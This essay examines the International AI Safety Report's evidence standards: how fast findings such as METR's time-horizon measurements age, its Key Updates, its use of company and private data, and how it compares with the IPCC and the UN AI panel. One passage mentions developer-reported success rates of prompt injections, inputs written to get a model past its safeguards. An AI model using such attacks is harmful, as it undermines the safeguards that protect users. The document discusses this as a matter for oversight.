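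Both sides of the argument want more transparency and better monitoring. According to Casper and colleagues, the 2024 essay also called for a registry and for incident reporting, but gave regulators no particular role in either. Bommasani and several of his co-authors have since said that governments should require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices. The two sides still disagree, mostly about how much evidence a government needs before it restricts what companies may build or release.

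The 2026 Report would explain the evidence dilemma more clearly if it distinguished early measures by cost and reversibility. It mostly discusses early action as if it were one thing, but a duty to report accidents is usually cheaper and easier to reverse than a ban. The Report does say that China, the EU and the US have begun to introduce safety evaluations, disclosure rules and incident reporting, and that these measures produce more evidence. Pointing out that such rules carry less risk when evidence is thin would still be a finding, not a recommendation. Under Principle 11, governments would have to decide for themselves whether to adopt them.

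## Do these standards suit a field that changes within months?

Writing on the 2025 Report finished on 5 December 2024. Later that month, OpenAI announced early test results for o3, a model that scored far higher than earlier ones on some of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. The Report was due out in January, so Bengio added a Chair's note to the front of the finished text.

In the note, he says that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning, which he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. He asks readers of the risk assessments to remember that AI has become more capable since the team wrote them. He thinks the results could affect subjects including cyberattacks, biological attacks, jobs and loss of control. He doesn't say how any assessment should change, and he could hardly have done so, because nobody had yet published anything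 about how o3 performed in real use.

The 2026 Report had a similar gap. It draws on evidence published before December 2025 and came out nine weeks later, on 3 February 2026. That is quick for a document with more than 1,100 references, but the evidence continues to age after publication. In December 2026, the newest research in the latest edition is a year old.

### How one finding aged

The 2026 Report states that AI agents can reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. The first Key Update, which the UK government published four months earlier, gave a figure of over two hours. Both figures are probably right, because they seem to be based on different standards of success.

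METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, describes how it arrives at such figures in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and records how long they take. It then gives each task to an AI agent six times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. The 80% horizon is much shorter. *tdko's Shortform*, by a forum user (tdo, 2025), lists OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes for the 50% horizon and 25 minutes for the 80% horizon. The Key Update gives the 50% figure and labels it as such. The half hour in the 2026 Report looks like the 80% figure, but the Report's page of key developments uses only the word "reliably" and doesn't give a success rate.

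METR's results have since moved a long way:

| METR's result | Leading model | Length of task, in human time |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes (50% success) |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 5 hours (50% success) |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours (50% success) |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and others | about a work week (success rate not stated) |

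The December result came out after the evidence cut-off. METR added three more models on the day the 2026 Report appeared and the day after, and Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted that the 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she thought this was much too low, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

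Faisal (2026) gives the November figure in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing a report in The Information, and adds that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours and the figure is for 50% success, the horizon has grown about 17-fold since GPT-5. Doubling every 3.6 months would give about 20-fold growth, so the figure probably is for 50% success. At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold in a year and by about half in the nine weeks between the cut-off and publication.

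These numbers are less exact than they look. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test it properly. In May 2026, METR warned that any result above 16 hours was unreliable with its tasks at the time. It has since added longer ones, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The tasks also have clearer instructions than most paid work, and answers that a computer can check.

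The models did worse on work that needs judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Bengio and colleagues had described capabilities as "jagged", meaning a system can excel at a hard task and fail at a simpler one. That description has held up much better than the half-hour figure, and other descriptions of this kind will probably outlast the figures too. A minister could still use the 2026 Report to learn what kinds of mistake AI systems make, but should look up current figures for what they can do.

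### Key Updates

The series publishes Key Updates to address this delay. In the foreword to the first, Bengio wrote that AI was developing too quickly for a single yearly publication to keep up, with significant changes coming within months and sometimes weeks. That Update, published in October 2025, covered new capabilities and their implications for several risks. For example, it reported that the best models correctly answered about 26% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, up from less than 5% for models from early 2024. The second Update, published in November, covered safeguards and risk management.

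The two Key Updates had smaller writing teams, with 18 writers listed for the first and 13 for the second, compared with more than 30 for the 2026 Report. The Expert Advisory Panel gave technical feedback on both, and both list Senior Advisers. Five outside specialists also commented on the first and three on the second. Neither update has the long lists of industry and civil society reviewers found in the full editions. However, the Australian government's page for the International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025) names four Australian organisations from those sectors as contributors, so the review may have been wider than the document shows. Accepting a lighter review for the sake of speed seems fair for a text this short, provided that readers can see which reviewers took part.

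The timing of the Updates was less helpful. The first came almost nine months after the January 2025 edition, the second about six weeks later, and the next full edition ten weeks after that. An Update in May or June would have done more to shorten the longest gap.

The same thing may be happening again. The Australian page, updated on 1 June 2026, still mentioned only two Key Updates. No Key Update seems to have followed the 2026 Report since then, and the next edition has no public date. If the series has no fixed schedule, an official cannot tell whether the lack of an update means that little has changed or that nobody has had time to write up the changes.

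### The case that the standards are too loose

A faster report has to rely on more unchecked work, and the supply of such work is growing. In October 2025, arXiv, the site where most AI researchers post their preprints, stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had already accepted them. It said generative AI had made such papers quick and easy to write. arXiv's moderators still check papers that report new research only for relevance and basic standards, and don't referee the results.

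The report's roughly 30 writers, most of whom have other jobs, must find the good papers among a growing number. The six quality criteria may also help less than they did, because an AI model can now write a presentable limitations section for a weak study.

Company results raise a different worry, since a company decides which of its tests to publish. The second Key Update, for example, lists among its highlights a decline in the success rate of prompt injections, which are inputs written to get an AI model past its safeguards. Only the main text and a chart add that the developers themselves reported the rates. Attackers given ten tries still succeeded about half the time, so the companies didn't withhold all unfavorable results. But a developer can train a model against the attacks it knows about, which may partly explain the falling rate.

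Checking the most important sources would be more useful than admitting only peer-reviewed research, which would make the report's evidence older without telling readers anything about the companies' unpublished tests. The team already sends early drafts to outside specialists. It could ask two of them to check the data behind each preprint or company result that supports a headline finding, and then publish what they found. For a few dozen sources, that might take weeks instead of the months a journal needs.

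### The case that they are too tight

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) makes the opposite complaint, that the Interim Report relied only on published sources and had no way to take in proprietary or classified data or views from the public. It points out that much of the best information on what the newest systems can do belongs to the companies that build them. The paper grew out of a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative held in July 2024, two months after the Interim Report. It also praises that report, and two of the paper's authors, Kwan Yee Ng and Scott Singer, are in the writing group of the 2026 Report.

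Companies have reviewed drafts since the 2025 Report, and a reviewer can mention an unpublished result in a comment. This is much less than a formal channel with rules on who may see the data and how to cite it. Under the present standard, the writers may cite a company's published claim about its own model, but they have no established way to use the private data that would show whether the claim is true.

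Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows why such data matters. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to the model, citing a leap in its hacking ability, so most outsiders could not repeat the company's tests. METR added a time horizon for an early version in May, but that measure doesn't show how good a model is at finding unknown flaws in real software. A government would want to know this when deciding how urgently to repair its own systems. Governments without access had to rely largely on what Anthropic and the selected organisations chose to publish.

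Researchers with access to a company's private data may still be unable to publish important evidence or interpret it confidently. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Newsroom America summarises the result as a possible doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the published text, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on them. Even with access to the evidence, researchers at METR and Anthropic remained quite uncertain how to interpret much of it.

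The International AI Safety Report could use private data if an independent body examined it and published its conclusions with a note on what is missing. The report's writers could then cite those conclusions like any other source. Readers would have to trust the examiners, but they already have to trust companies' own accounts, and an examiner with no product to sell is more likely to be reliable. Classified data would be harder to handle, since few governments would show it to an international writing team.

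Public submissions would be simpler to arrange but slow to read. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, lets people with relevant expertise register as reviewers of its drafts. Its authors answer tens of thousands of comments on a major report, and the panel publishes the comments and replies. A team that has to finish within a year couldn't do that without many more staff, but it could accept a few pages of evidence from anyone who asked.

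### Two other designs

The IPCC and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI both assess research for governments, and each has made different choices.

| | International AI Safety Report | IPCC | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Published work, including preprints and company documents | Mostly peer-reviewed research, other literature under set rules | Published work, including preprints, company posts and news stories |
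| Speed | Yearly so far, plus two Key Updates | Five to seven years | Yearly, with shorter briefs planned |
| Government approval | None, though nominees comment on drafts | Line by line for the summary | None |
| Dissent | A footnote or appendix, under the 2024 rules | Recorded on request | Broad agreement, with no member bound to every point |

According to Pouget and colleagues, representatives of 195 member states must approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line. A government that has agreed to every sentence finds it hard to reject the science later, and many countries have built the findings into their policies. But this process takes time and reduces the IPCC's independence somewhat. Pouget and colleagues note that critics have accused the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of political compromise.

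A cycle that long could not work for general-purpose AI. If one had begun when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, the report would appear between late 2027 and late 2029. Line-by-line approval would also have given the United States a say over the wording of the 2026 Report. The United States did not support that report, but it could still be published because no government had to approve it.

The IPCC's rules on sources are easier to adopt. IPCC authors give priority to peer-reviewed research but may use other literature if they take responsibility for its quality. They must also supply copies of anything reviewers cannot easily find. The rules generally exclude newspapers and magazines as scientific sources and exclude blogs altogether. The requirement to check and share unreviewed sources would suit the AI report well, but the ban on blogs would exclude the November measurements that METR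 published on its blog.

The UN panel's design is closer to that of the AI report. The General Assembly set it up in 2025, and its 40 members come from all five UN regions. They serve in a personal capacity and had full discretion over what their preliminary report included (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). They must describe disagreements as well as consensus and may not prescribe policy. The panel released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, according to the report's page, five days before a UN conference on AI governance in Geneva. The next annual report is to inform a second conference in May 2027, and the panel plans briefs on fast-moving subjects in the meantime.

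The UN panel used very recent evidence, including Epoch AI data dated 28 May 2026, less than five weeks before publication. Its reference list repeats a paper on flattery by AI chatbots in consecutive entries, which suggests haste. The list also includes a blog post by Google's chief executive without marking it as a company source. The International AI Safety Report marks such sources with an asterisk, which is imperfect but better than no mark.

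The UN panel has a broader scope than the 2026 Report. It covers human rights, children, culture and the environment, several of which the 2026 Report left out. It also has more standing because it can claim to speak to every UN member state. But it goes into less depth, covering seven broad areas in 46 pages before the references, while the 2026 Report has about three times as many pages. Because its mandate excludes military uses of AI, the panel also left out part of the risk from chemical and biological weapons.

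Pouget and colleagues had recommended a different arrangement, in which the UN would run a slow process with governments closely involved, as the IPCC does, and a separate body of scientists would report each year on the risks of advanced AI. They warned that a purely scientific panel inside the UN might dilute the content on risk without gaining the political support that government involvement brings. The UN chose something close to such a panel. Governments can discuss its findings at the conferences, but they don't negotiate the text, so nothing commits them to accepting it.

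As a result, two scientist-led reports now appear every year, and some of the same people work on both. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. At least four more of the UN panel's 40 members have had a role in the International AI Safety Report: Hoda Heidari as a writer, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf as Senior Advisers, and Balaraman Ravindran as India's nominee. The UN panel also uses the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting early and waiting. Pouget and colleagues favoured sharing some experts, which saves effort and helps to prevent needless contradictions. Sharing experts also makes agreement between the two reports weaker evidence than it would be if separate groups had written them.
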